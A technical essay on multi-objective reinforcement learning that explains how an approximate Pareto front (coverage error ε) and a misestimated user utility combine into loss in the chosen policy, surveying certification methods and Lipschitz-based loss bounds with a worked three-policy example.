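# How an approximate Pareto front and a misestimated utility combine into loss in the selected policy

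## Choosing a policy from a computed set, and where errors enter

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for tasks with conflicting measures of success. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives a single number, the reward, after each action. It learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. A single number is a poor fit for many tasks. A dam operator, for example, wants to store water for farmers downstream but also to release enough to keep the lake from flooding its shores. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object to combining such aims into one reward beforehand, because the engineer who does so settles a trade-off that other people should decide. The alternative is to compute a set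 of policies that balance the aims differently, then choose among them using an estimate of what the user values. The set may lack the policy the user would have liked best, and the estimate may be wrong.

### Value vectors and utility functions

The usual model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Only the reward function differs from the single-objective model: it returns a vector with one number per objective. The discounted sum of these vectors over one run of a policy is the return of that run. The expected return is the policy's value vector,

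v = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward vectors at successive steps.

Vectors, unlike single numbers, can't always be ranked. If one dam policy supplies more water and another floods less often, their value vectors alone don't determine which to run. A utility function u ranks them by turning each value vector into a single number, higher for vectors the user prefers. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) assume that someone always applies such a function before a policy runs, even if only implicitly while deciding.

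The simplest utility is a linear one, which sums the objectives using non-negative weights that add up to 1. It fits whenever the objectives have prices. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine whose policies yield different quantities of several minerals, where the weights are the day's normalised prices per kilo. Other users care about balance between the objectives. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) use the minimum over the objectives as a utility designed for fairness, so a gain on the objective that is already highest adds no utility.

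A third family uses thresholds. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies an ordering in which the user ranks the objectives by priority and sets thresholds for them. The comparison goes down the list, counts an objective only up to its threshold, and stops at the first one on which two vectors still differ. A dam operator could require a certain degree of flood safety and compare policies on water supply only once they all reach it. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) cites Debreu's proof that no utility function represents a lexicographic order. Over a finite set of policies, however, one always exists, because the policies can be numbered from worst to best, but the gaps between those numbers don't measure how much a user loses.

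From here on, u acts on the value vector, which is the vector of expected returns. This suits a policy that will run many times. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs a day and cares about average power consumption, throughput and latency. If u acts on each episode's return instead, as would suit a patient who undergoes a treatment once, nothing changes when u is linear. When u is non-linear, the value vector may not determine a policy's expected utility, and a set that records only value vectors then lacks the information needed to choose between policies. In a two-step problem from Vamplew and Foale, with the minimum as utility, a policy that adapts its last action to the reward already received and a policy that tosses a coin both have the value vector (4, 4), but the first gets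 a utility of 4 in every episode and the second gets 2 on average.

One small example will serve all the way through. There are two objectives, more is better on both, and three policies have the value vectors

A = (6, 6), B = (9, 2), C = (2, 9).

The utility is linear, w·first + (1−w)·second, where w is the weight on the first objective. At w = 0.5, A has a utility of 6, and B and C each have a utility of 5.5.

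### The Pareto front and coverage sets

We can rule out some policies without knowing u. One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A user for whom more of any objective is always better, other things equal, will never want the dominated policy. The Pareto front consists of the achievable value vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. In the example, none of A, B and C dominates another, but A would dominate a policy worth (5, 5).

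The front can be very large, and it is often infinite when policies may randomise. A user needs a coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function in a stated class. If the class is all increasing functions, this is a Pareto coverage set, which keeps one policy for each vector on the front. A convex coverage set is enough for linear functions, since it contains a best policy for every choice of weights, and it is often much smaller.

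The assumed class of utility functions has to be right, though. Roijers and colleagues show why with the mining example. Suppose one policy sends the equipment to a site with only the first mineral, another sends it to a site with only the second, and a third sends it to a site with both but less of each. If the mixed site is poor enough, no set of weights makes the third policy the best, so the convex coverage set leaves it out. An owner who wants to keep two groups of clients at least partly satisfied may still prefer that policy.

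Randomisation can avoid this problem. Hayes and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Vamplew and others, explain that mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set are enough to serve every increasing utility function. The small set therefore suffices if the user accepts a random choice of policy. A patient would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and people living below a dam would not want a policy that might empty the reservoir, however good its average outcome.

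### Choosing after computing

Roijers and colleagues divide the work into a planning or learning phase, a selection phase and an execution phase. In a-posteriori selection, preferences enter only in the selection phase. This suits problems where the weights change faster than anyone can recompute a policy. Their example is a public transport system that pays for its pollution with credits whose market price fluctuates. It also suits people who cannot put an abstract value on something like a lost view but can choose between actual plans.

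The first step is to compute a finite solution set S. A simple method runs a single-objective learner repeatedly with different weights and keeps the resulting policies. *C-MORL* (2024) stores each policy in the set with its vector of expected returns. Work on language models often uses one model in place of many. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt, for instance 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and train a single model to follow them. Each setting of the weights then acts as a separate policy, and S is the set of available settings.

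The next step is to elicit û, the estimate of u used to choose a policy, often by asking the user to compare pairs of outcomes. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, needed about 40 such comparisons per participant to fit linear weights over the results of a transplant allocation system. They then optimised a new policy for those weights, whereas a-posteriori selection would have picked one from an already computed set. The last step is to apply û to the recorded value vector of every policy in S and take the policy with the highest result.

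In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) applied the whole procedure to a problem facing the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which has far more applicants than housing. They built 25 candidate allocation policies, each a small decision tree. For each one, they drew random weights over 17 attributes and a random depth from one to three levels, then computed the best feasible tree. One attribute measures effectiveness as the expected number of people still housed after a year, two measure how easy the tree is to read, and the other fourteen concern fairness between groups. They then used simulated users' answers to pairwise comparisons to narrow down the weights and recommend one of the 25 policies. They had planned trials with the agency's policy-makers but not yet run them.

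### Where the errors come in

Every kind of error that matters here can occur in the housing case. First, good policies may be missing from S. Twenty-five random draws are a thin sample of the ways to weight 17 attributes, and a policy-maker's own weights may lie far from all of them. More computation helps only if it targets the right regions. Lee and colleagues found that training concentrated on balanced weights was sufficient when harmlessness traded off against helpfulness, but that the same approach collapsed the front for humor against helpfulness. A developer doesn't know before training which regions are hard. The coverage error ε measures how far S falls short of the Pareto front. It is the smallest number such that every vector on the front has a member of S at most ε worse on each objective. The next section covers how an algorithm can certify ε.

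The recorded value vectors may also be wrong. With a complete model of the problem, a planner can often compute them exactly. A learning algorithm must estimate them from a limited number of runs, usually with neural networks, which add further error. The housing study uses both exact and estimated values. A tree's branches can be counted exactly, but the number of people it would keep housed is estimated from the records of 22,165 people who passed through the existing system. That estimate depends on assumptions, which the data cannot verify, about how the system assigned housing. The value-estimation error η is the largest error in the recorded values on any objective. It does the most harm where utility jumps, because a policy just short of a threshold may be recorded as just above it and judged adequate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning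 for Stochastic Environments* (2024) notes that thresholded orderings are particularly sensitive to noisy estimates, and predicts that the problem will be worse with neural networks than in the simple tabular setting it examines.

The estimated utility û is another source of error. People's answers are noisy, especially, as Zilberstein and colleagues remark, when two options have nearly equal utility. The fitted family can also be wrong. For example, no choice of weights turns a linear function into the minimum. Even a good fit may be on a different scale from u, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no choice. The utility error δ is therefore the largest gap between u and û over the value vectors in S after û has been put on the scale of u. A later section covers how to measure δ.

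An error in a policy's estimated value can also cause that policy to be missing from S. Many algorithms discard dominated policies during learning, based on their current value estimates, so an underestimate can permanently remove a good policy.

### Total loss and its two parts

All this matters to the user only through the policy that finally runs. The total loss is the true utility of the best achievable policy minus the true utility of the chosen one. Adding and subtracting the true utility of the best policy in S gives

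total loss = [u(best achievable) − u(best in S)] + [u(best in S) − u(chosen)].

The first bracket is the coverage loss and the second is the selection loss. Suppose the best achievable policy has a utility of 10, the best member of S has 9, and the policy selected using û has 7. The total loss is 3, of which 1 is coverage loss and 2 is selection loss. Neither loss can be negative, since every member of S is achievable and the chosen policy belongs to S.

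The split is an identity, so it holds for linear and non-linear utilities, with or without jumps, and for errors of any size. Rodriguez-Soto proves that a strictly increasing utility can lack a maximising policy even in a finite problem. In that case, the least upper bound of the achievable utilities replaces the utility of the best achievable policy. S always has a best member because it is finite.

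Every utility in the formula is the true utility u evaluated at a true value vector, so the estimate û and the recorded values affect the loss only by changing which policy is chosen. Once S is fixed, missing policies account for the coverage loss, and errors in the recorded values or in û can add only to the selection loss.

Hayes and colleagues warn that inexact values can lead the user to pass over the best policy, and can also make the chosen policy perform differently than expected. Only the first harm counts as loss here. A user who expected a utility of 8 and gets 7 has reason to be disappointed, but the total loss is zero if no policy could give more than 7.

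The same guide recommends two measures of a solution set's usefulness. The expected utility metric averages, over a distribution of users, the utility each user gets from the best member of S for them. Maximal utility loss is the coverage loss under the least favourable utility function in a class. Both are calculated as if each user chose with the true u, so the selection loss is zero by construction. An algorithm can therefore score well on either measure even if its users choose with a poor û and end up with policies they don't want.

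## What an ε-approximate front guarantees

In symbols, the coverage error ε is the smallest number for which every vector v on the Pareto front has some member v′ of S with

v′ᵢ ≥ vᵢ − ε on every objective i.

In the running example, suppose a planner finds B = (9, 2) and C = (2, 9) but misses A = (6, 6). B is 3 better than A on the first objective but 4 worse on the second, and the reverse is true of C. A surplus on one objective doesn't make up for a shortfall on another, so {B, C} has an ε of 4.

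The condition must hold for every point on the front. A guarantee that every member of S lies near the front is much weaker. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves a guarantee of this weaker kind, that policies optimal for objectives learned from preferences are close to Pareto-optimal for the true objectives. A set containing only B would satisfy this weaker guarantee with no error, even though B falls 7 short of C on the second objective.

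### Ratios and linear utilities

Work on combinatorial optimisation usually measures the shortfall as a ratio. The multiplicative ε is the smallest number for which every v on the front has a v′ in S with (1 + ε)v′ᵢ ≥ vᵢ on every objective. B's second value would have to triple to match A's, so {B, C} has a multiplicative ε of 2. Ratios stay the same when an objective's units change from euros to cents, whereas an additive ε depends on how the objectives are scaled. But ratios need positive values, and many rewards are negative because they penalise something, such as burning fuel. Adding a constant to make them positive changes the ratios. Below, ε is additive unless stated otherwise.

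A weaker condition is enough if every user has a linear utility. For each weight vector w, some v′ in S must satisfy w·v′ ≥ w·v − ε for every achievable v. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) calls such a set an ε-convex coverage set. A set with an additive ε guarantee meets this condition with the same ε, because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The converse can fail by a wide margin. With A missing from {B, C}, a linear user loses at most 0.5, at a weight of 0.5, but a user whose utility is the minimum loses 4.

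The linear condition is equivalent to requiring that, for every vector on the front, some random mixture of members of S is at most ε worse on each objective. For example, an even mixture of B and C has expected value (5.5, 5.5), which is 0.5 below A on both objectives. Diakonikolas (2011), in *Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, defines the multiplicative version and shows how much smaller such sets can be than those that meet the stricter definition. If the front is a straight line segment, its two endpoints satisfy the linear condition with ε = 0, while the stricter definition may require many points along the segment.

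| Solution set S | Additive ε | Multiplicative ε | Largest loss over all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {B, C} | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| {A} | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| {B} | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |

{A} is a better set than {B, C} by either version of ε, but {B, C} is better for users with linear utilities. Reporting an algorithm's ε without stating which kind it is therefore omits important information.

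### Why small covers exist

These guarantees are useful largely because a good cover can be much smaller than the front, as Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) proved in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*. They were motivated by the problem of deciding which websites to search for a list of records when each site has its own cost, delay and quality. In problems like this, the front typically grows exponentially with the size of the problem. But for any multiplicative ε and a fixed number of objectives, there is a cover whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε.

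The proof divides the range of each objective into bands, with the top of each band 1 + ε times its bottom, so that the bands form a grid. Two vectors in the same cell differ by at most that factor on every objective, so either can represent the other, and keeping one front vector from each occupied cell gives a cover. *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (Marinescu, Razak and Wilson, 2012) gives the example of (3.1, 2.9) and (3, 3.05), which share a cell when ε = 0.1 although neither dominates the other.

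If values run from 1 to 1,000 and ε is 0.1, each objective has 73 bands. With two objectives, 73 policies are enough, because the policy with the highest second value in each band of the first objective covers the others in that band. With three objectives, the same argument gives 73², or 5,329. Diakonikolas gives a general bound of order (4m/ε)^(d−1), where d is the number of objectives and all values lie between 2^(−m) and 2^m. This bound does not depend on how many policies the front contains, but it grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

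A small cover can exist and still be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that an algorithm can build a cover in polynomial time exactly when it can solve the gap problem in polynomial time. In the gap problem, the algorithm receives a target value for each objective and must either return a solution that meets all the targets or establish that no solution beats all of them by a factor of 1 + ε.

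Errors also compound if a planner prunes its candidates at every step of a sequential problem. If one vector covers a second within a factor of 1 + ε, and the second covers a third within the same factor, the first covers the third only within (1 + ε)². Marinescu and colleagues therefore allow a factor of (1 + ε)^(1/t) at each of their method's t steps. Even with this smaller tolerance, on their smallest two-objective problems the method kept an average of 87 vectors with ε = 0.1, compared with about 3,600 with exact pruning. The exact method also finished on fewer of the problems.

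The definition of ε refers to the whole front, but a learning algorithm has access only to the policies it has found. It can still bound ε if it can prove that some regions contain no achievable vector. Three methods do this in different ways.

### Optimistic linear support

With two objectives and linear utilities, each policy's utility is a straight line in the weight w. B gives 2 + 7w and C gives 9 − 7w. The best utility available from S follows whichever line is highest and bends where the highest line changes. These bends and the two ends of the weight range are the corner weights.

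Optimistic linear support calls an exact single-objective solver at successive corner weights and adds the resulting policies to S. It needs to check only corner weights because, by a theorem Cheng proved in 1988, the largest loss occurs at one of them. Between neighbouring corner weights, the best utility from S is a straight line, while the true optimum is a maximum over many lines and therefore convex. The gap between them is also convex, so it is largest at one of the two corner weights.

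The method picks the corner weight with the largest possible improvement. For each corner weight, a linear program finds the highest utility a vector could have there without exceeding the optimum at any weight already solved. Subtracting the best utility from S at that corner weight gives the possible improvement. The largest improvement over all corner weights is a certified bound on the loss of any user with a linear utility function.

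On the running example, the solver finds B at w = 1 and C at w = 0, each with a utility of 9. No achievable vector can exceed 9 on either objective, so the most optimistic candidate is (9, 9). At the corner weight 0.5, that candidate would have a utility of 9, against 5.5 from S, so the certified bound is 3.5. Solving at 0.5 finds A, which ties with C at the new corner weight 3/7 and with B at 4/7. Since A is optimal at equal weights, the objectives of any remaining vector sum to at most 12, and the bound drops to about 0.43. Solving at these two weights finds nothing better, so the bound reaches zero after five calls to the solver.

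A bound of zero here guarantees zero loss only for users with linear utility functions. If A were worth (5, 5) instead, it would still be on the Pareto front, but the solver would never return it. The method would stop with a certified bound of zero even though the additive ε of {B, C} was 3.

*Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) applies this approach to problems in which several agents must coordinate, and reports that stopping early yields an ε-approximate set in a fraction of the time. Exact solvers are too slow for many larger problems, so *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty* (Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, 2014) adapts the method to approximate solvers. A solver with a known error may have missed a better policy at a weight it has already handled, so the linear program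 has to raise its limits by that error. A new policy may also dominate an old one, which means recomputing all the corner weights. The paper proves that the largest loss still lies at a corner weight and that the method ends with a set as accurate as its solver.

The paper defines the solver's error ε as a fraction of the optimum but adds ε as an absolute amount in the linear program, which matters when applying the result. If a solver with a 5% error returns a utility of 6, the optimum could be as high as 6/0.95, or about 6.32, so the limit must rise by about 0.32 rather than 0.05.

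When the solver's error is unknown, the method tries corner weights in random order and stops without certifying a bound. This is usually the case with neural networks. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which combines optimistic linear support with deep Q-learning, acknowledges that it has no upper bounds on the quality of the approximation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) replaces the stopping rule based on improvement with a fixed number of iterations, so the run ends when the budget runs out and its ending is not evidence of the front's quality.

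Alegre and colleagues change how the algorithm chooses the next weight. At each state, the algorithm can take the action that looks best according to any of its stored policies, and this combined policy is at least as good as each of them. The algorithm trains next at the corner weight where the estimated gain from the combined policy is largest. This gain is a lower bound on the possible improvement, so it helps decide where to train, but a small gain doesn't show that little is missing. However, they prove that the final set is within ε of optimal for every weight if the learner's error is bounded.

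### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation

Users with non-linear utilities may need policies that no weight vector selects. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2025) introduces Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which bounds the distance to the Pareto front itself.

IPRO first maximises each objective separately to get the ideal point, which combines the highest values of all objectives. It also finds a lower limit for each objective, so the whole front lies in the box between these limits and the ideal point. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a point in the box, called a referent, and uses a solver to look for a Pareto-optimal policy that is better than the referent on every objective. If the solver returns a policy, IPRO discards everything that policy dominates. It also discards everything better than the policy on all objectives, since no policy can achieve those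 values if the returned one is Pareto optimal. If the solver finds no such policy, IPRO discards everything better than the referent on all objectives. The solver's task is close to the gap problem of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis.

After each step, a finite set U of upper-bound points marks the corners of the region where undiscovered vectors could still lie. Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives

ε ≤ max over u in U of [min over v in S of ‖u − v‖∞],

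where ‖u − v‖∞ is the largest difference between u and v on any objective. The reasoning is short. Every undiscovered vector on the front lies at or below some u on all objectives, so a member of S that is close to u cannot be much worse than that vector. Röpke and colleagues use the same two-sided distance to define the error itself. It counts surpluses as well as shortfalls, so it is never smaller than the one-sided ε used here, and the bound holds for both.

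Once IPRO has found B and C, the only upper-bound point in the example is (9, 9), and the bound is 7, while the true ε is 4. A call with the referent (2, 2) returns A and replaces (9, 9) with (6, 9) and (9, 6), each 3 away from A. S is now complete, but the algorithm has not yet verified this, so the bound is 3. Two further calls, with referents (6, 2) and (2, 6), find no new points, and the bound falls to zero.

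If each objective's range is ten times the tolerance, IPRO needs at most 10² − 9² = 19 calls with two objectives, 271 with three and 3,439 with four. Each call may take a lot of computation, though. One way to carry out a call is to maximise the sum of the objectives, with the referent as a set of minimum requirements. For a known problem with finitely many states and actions, a planner can do this in polynomial time if policies may randomise. For deterministic policies with memory, finding a Pareto-optimal policy that beats a given referent is NP-hard. The paper's experiments use deep reinforcement learning instead, which can fail to find such a policy even when one exists.

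Such a failure can completely invalidate the bound. Suppose the solver misses A and reports that nothing beats (2, 2). IPRO then discards everything above that point, and B and C become the upper-bound points. The certified error is zero, but the true ε is 4. A procedure added to IPRO corrects earlier steps when a later policy contradicts them, but it can't help here because the algorithm has already stopped and will find no later policy.

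### Sampling weights by regret

The third method comes from robot planning, where computing even one plan can be slow. *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Wilde and colleagues, 2024) shows why spacing the weights evenly, a common approach, is wasteful. For a vehicle that trades path length against discomfort, evenly spaced weights produced several nearly identical trajectories and left a large gap in the front.

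Their alternative uses the fact that the optimal cost is concave in the weights. They minimise costs, and each plan's weighted cost is linear in the weights. The optimal cost is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. The plan that is optimal at weights w′ has a cost line that touches the optimal-cost curve at w′ and lies on or above it everywhere else. This line is the tangent at w′, the first-order approximation to the curve. If the robot uses this plan when the true weights are w*, the extra cost, or regret, equals the error of that approximation at w*.

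Measuring the regret directly would require the optimal cost at w*, which means solving the planning problem again. Concavity provides a cheaper bound. Take as many solved weight vectors as there are objectives, and draw a flat surface P through their optimal costs. Between those weights, a concave function cannot dip below P. The distance from P up to the lowest tangent is therefore at least as large as the regret. A linear program finds where this distance is greatest by maximising

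x − P(w), subject to x ≤ w·f(sᵢ) for each of the solved plans sᵢ,

where f(sᵢ) is the plan's vector of costs and w ranges over the neighbourhood, the region between the chosen weights.

The algorithm starts with a single neighbourhood, each corner of which puts all the weight on one objective. It repeatedly takes the neighbourhood with the largest bound, solves the planning problem at the weight vector where that bound occurs, and splits the neighbourhood there. It can stop after a set number of solves or once the largest remaining bound is below a target. When it stops, the largest remaining bound holds for every weight vector.

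Translated from costs to utilities, the running example gives the same bounds as optimistic linear support, 3.5 with B and C and 0.43 once A is found. With more objectives, the bounds can differ. Optimistic linear support uses every solved weight in each linear program, which can tighten the bound, while a neighbourhood uses only its own corners, which keeps each program small.

This certificate, too, assumes an exact solver. With an inexact one, Botros and colleagues compare each plan with the best one discovered so far. This restores the concave shape but bounds the regret only relative to the discovered plans. They found that a poor solver could bring this bound to zero too early, so their modified algorithm keeps sampling when the bound reaches zero. If the solver has a known approximation factor, the regret relative to the true optimum can still be bounded.

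### Certified and measured errors

Many papers report an ε that no algorithm has certified. Röpke and colleagues, for instance, compare each final set with the best known front, which they build by pooling the results of every algorithm over all runs. The pooled front contains only policies that at least one algorithm found, so if every algorithm misses A, the best known front is {B, C}, and a set containing both gets a measured ε of zero.

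When the recorded values are exact, a measured ε is a lower bound on the true ε, because a more complete front could reveal larger gaps, and a valid certificate gives an upper bound. Reporting both would show the range in which the true ε lies. If the recorded values can be wrong by up to η on each objective, a certificate's bound for linear users must grow by 2η, because a member of S may be up to η worse than recorded and the optimum at a solved weight may be up to η higher.

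Comparing with an exact solution avoids the problem of a missing policy, but it is possible only where an exact solver can finish. Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues tested their method on 12 small road-maintenance problems, for which the exact solver took about 40 minutes on average. They could not tell whether their approximate solver would do as well on larger problems, because they had no exact solutions to compare against.

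Testing only a sample of preferences gives an even weaker guarantee. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reports the mean and maximum of a residual, also called ε, over the preferences it evaluates. This residual concerns how often policies visit each state and action, not their value vectors, and its maximum over the sample does not bound it at other preferences.

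Whether loss is measured by its maximum or its mean matters even when the front is fully known. For {B, C}, the largest loss for a linear user is 0.5. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average loss is about 0.04, since A is the best policy for one user in seven. But if users' weights cluster around 0.5, they all lose close to the maximum.

An algorithm can focus on the weights users are likely to have, but the gain depends on predicting those weights correctly. Botros and colleagues multiply each neighbourhood's bound by the probability that a user's weights fall inside it, and split the neighbourhood with the largest product. They advise against minimising average regret alone, because doing so can favour a large group of weights that all lead to nearly the same plan. Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues instead sample weights from the expected range. With one second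 per call to the solver, this reduced the maximum error inside that range from 70.2 to 61.7 but raised the maximum over all weights from 70.2 to 95.2.

### A good policy in S can go unchosen

Like maximal utility loss, all these guarantees concern only the best member of S for each user, regardless of which policy û selects. They do not limit how bad the other members can be, and adding a terrible policy to S leaves ε unchanged.

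A lower ε can come with a worse outcome. Suppose a user's true utility is the minimum of the two objectives. The set {A} has an ε of 3, but the user is certain to get A, which gives a utility of 6 and no loss. Adding B and C reduces ε to zero. If the elicited utility is linear with a weight of 0.9 on the first objective, the selection step then picks B, and the user gets a utility of 2 even though A is still in the set.

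## From distance on the front to lost utility

With a coverage error of 4, the user may lose 4 units of utility, half a unit or none, depending on u. For many utility functions, the loss is at most a constant times ε. For others, the user can lose all the attainable utility even when ε is 0.01.

### Worst-case and average loss

Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, argued that researchers should compare solution sets by what users get out of them. They proposed the two measures that the first section described in words. With F for the Pareto front, the formulas are

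maximal utility loss = max over u of [max over v in F of u(v) − max over v in S of u(v)],

expected utility = average over u of [max over v in S of u(v)].

The maximum is taken over a class of utility functions, and the average over a distribution of users. Subtracting expected utility from the same average computed for F gives a loss. For users with linear utilities and evenly spread weights, the expected utility is 7.25 for {B, C} and about 7.29 for the full front.

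Hayes and colleagues prefer both measures to the more common hypervolume, which is the volume of value space that S dominates above a reference point. In their dam-control experiment, one training iteration nearly doubled the expected utility but raised the hypervolume by only 30%. They also prefer ε to hypervolume, because ε can be converted into a statement about utility.

A computer can't try every utility function in a large class, so Röpke and colleagues draw random increasing functions and report the worst loss among them. Each function is built from a grid of six cells per objective, with a random positive slope in each cell. The sample may miss the function with the greatest loss, so even with the true front this method gives only a lower bound on the maximal loss, and an upper bound needs a proof.

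### The Lε bound

Suppose u is increasing and has a Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm, which means that for any two value vectors

|u(v) − u(v′)| ≤ L · (largest difference between v and v′ on any objective).

Let v* be the user's favourite vector on the front. By the definition of ε, some v′ in S is at most ε worse than v* on each objective. Now build a vector m by taking the lower of v*ᵢ and v′ᵢ on every objective i. Then

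u(v′) ≥ u(m) ≥ u(v*) − Lε.

The left inequality holds because v′ is at least as high as m in every objective and u is increasing. The right one holds because m is between 0 and ε below v* in every objective. The best member of S is at least as good as v′, so the coverage loss is at most Lε. If L is known, a certified bound on ε from an algorithm such as IPRO therefore gives a certified bound on the coverage loss.

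When B replaces A = (6, 6), m is (6, 2), which leaves out B's surplus of 3 on the first objective. No policy needs to achieve m, but u must be increasing and Lipschitz there too.

The proof also assumes that v* exists. Rodriguez-Soto proves that in a finite problem where policies may randomise, every continuous utility has a best policy. This result covers Lipschitz utilities because every Lipschitz function is continuous.

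One reason the bound needs u to be increasing is that a surplus in an objective must never lower utility. Suppose the first objective is a lake level that the user wants as close to 6 as possible, so u = −|v₁ − 6|, which has L = 1. If the front consists of (6, 6) and (9, 5.9), a set containing only (9, 5.9) has an ε of 0.1, but the user loses 3 in utility. The two-sided distance that Röpke and colleagues use is 3 here, which gives a valid bound.

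The other reason is that the user's favourite policy must lie on the front. If the only achievable vectors are (9, 5.9) and (6, 1), the front is just (9, 5.9). A set containing it has zero error by either definition, but the user who wants a level of 6 still loses 3.

This can go wrong with the Chebyshev utility, which people generally treat as increasing. It scores a vector by the negative of its largest weighted distance from a reference vector r. More of an objective is better up to its value in r, but beyond that it increases the distance and can lower the score. Rodriguez-Soto describes the function as increasing, but one of his examples sets the reference for the first objective at 3.5 and includes a policy with a value of 4 on that objective. Placing r at or above the highest achievable value of every objective avoids the problem.

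On some fronts, a small shortfall does rule out a large surplus. *Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) proves that on a sufficiently smooth front, a one-sided distance between two points and their Euclidean distance differ by at most a constant factor. But that factor depends on the front. In the lake example, a shortfall of 0.1 comes with a surplus of 3, which is 30 times as large.

### Which norm L refers to

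A Lipschitz constant means nothing without the norm that goes with it. Many people would measure the distance between two value vectors in the Euclidean way, as the square root of the summed squares. A vector that is ε lower on each of n objectives is then ε√n away, and the same proof gives

coverage loss ≤ ε√n · L₂,

where L₂ is the Euclidean constant. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, use this form and credit it to Zintgraf and colleagues. Their paper trains one neural network to reproduce any trade-off on the front. It describes ε in words as a shortfall, but its formula uses the two-sided distance.

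The bound is false without the √n. If a user puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two objectives, L₂ is about 0.71. A policy that is 4 lower on both objectives gives this user 4 less utility, but 0.71 × 4 is only about 2.8. Multiplying by √2 raises the bound to 4.

For other utilities, the factor √n only loosens the bound. The minimum has L = 1 in both norms, so for {B, C} the Euclidean bound is 5.7 and the maximum-norm bound is 4. With the 17 attributes of the Los Angeles housing study, the Euclidean bound for a minimum utility would be about four times the maximum-norm bound. Computing L directly in the maximum norm is usually better. For a smooth increasing u, L is the largest value of the sum of its partial derivatives, so a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 has L = 1.

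*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tabulates these constants for many objectives, including the minimum and maximum of several. But it defines u as a function of how often a policy visits each state and action, so its constant for the maximum is the largest size of any single-step reward or cost. When u is a function of the value vector, the constant for the maximum is 1. Multiplying the tabulated constant by ε would therefore mix two distances.

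### How tight the bound is

For {B, C}, the bound is 4 both for linear users and for the user whose utility is the minimum. That user loses 4, but the largest loss for any linear user is 0.5, when w = 0.5.

Replacing A with B at that weight shows where the difference comes from. B is 4 lower on the second objective, which at half weight reduces the weighted sum by 2. B is also 3 higher on the first objective, which adds back 1.5, so the net loss is 0.5. The minimum puts full weight on whichever objective is lowest, so B's surplus on the first objective offsets none of the loss.

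Nothing smaller than Lε would work for all increasing utilities with constant L. To see this, take the vector v* on the front that S covers worst, and consider a user with

u(v) = L · minᵢ(vᵢ − v*ᵢ).

This user gets 0 from v*. Every other vector on the front is below v* on some objective, so it scores below 0. The best member of S is ε below v* on its worst objective and scores −Lε. The loss is therefore exactly Lε, which is also the maximal utility loss over the whole class. In the running example, v* is A, and this user is the one with the minimum utility, up to a constant. A tighter bound requires knowing more about the user, for instance that u is linear.

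ε therefore ranks solution sets by the outcome for the worst-off possible user, and this ranking may differ from the one for the actual users. Röpke and colleagues ran several algorithms on Minecart, a simulated cart that collects two ores while saving fuel. Two algorithms designed for linear utilities had the lowest ε, at 0.42. Two versions of IPRO had higher values, 0.54 and 0.66, but a lower maximal utility loss over the sampled utility functions than the linear-utility algorithms.

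Reymond and colleagues call ε highly pessimistic because a single missing vector produces a bad score even if the algorithm has learned the rest of the front exactly. They propose averaging the shortfalls over the front instead of taking the largest. For {B, C}, the shortfalls are 4 for A and zero for B and C, so the average is 1.33. If every vector on the front is equally likely to be a user's favourite, the expected loss is at most this average times the Lipschitz constant (and times √n if the constant is Euclidean).

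That is a strong assumption. With evenly spread linear weights, only one user in seven likes A best. Weighting each vector's shortfall by the share of users who like that vector best gives 4/7, or about 0.57, which is still 16 times the true average loss. The unweighted average also depends on how many near-identical vectors the front contains in each region, which has little to do with what users want.

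### The ratio version

If the solution set comes with a multiplicative guarantee, positive homogeneity of u replaces the Lipschitz constant. A utility is positively homogeneous if multiplying every objective by a positive number c multiplies the utility by c. Linear utilities, the minimum, the maximum and the geometric mean (√(v₁v₂) for two objectives) all have this property. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, study the geometric mean as a way to reward balance between objectives and call it Nash social welfare.

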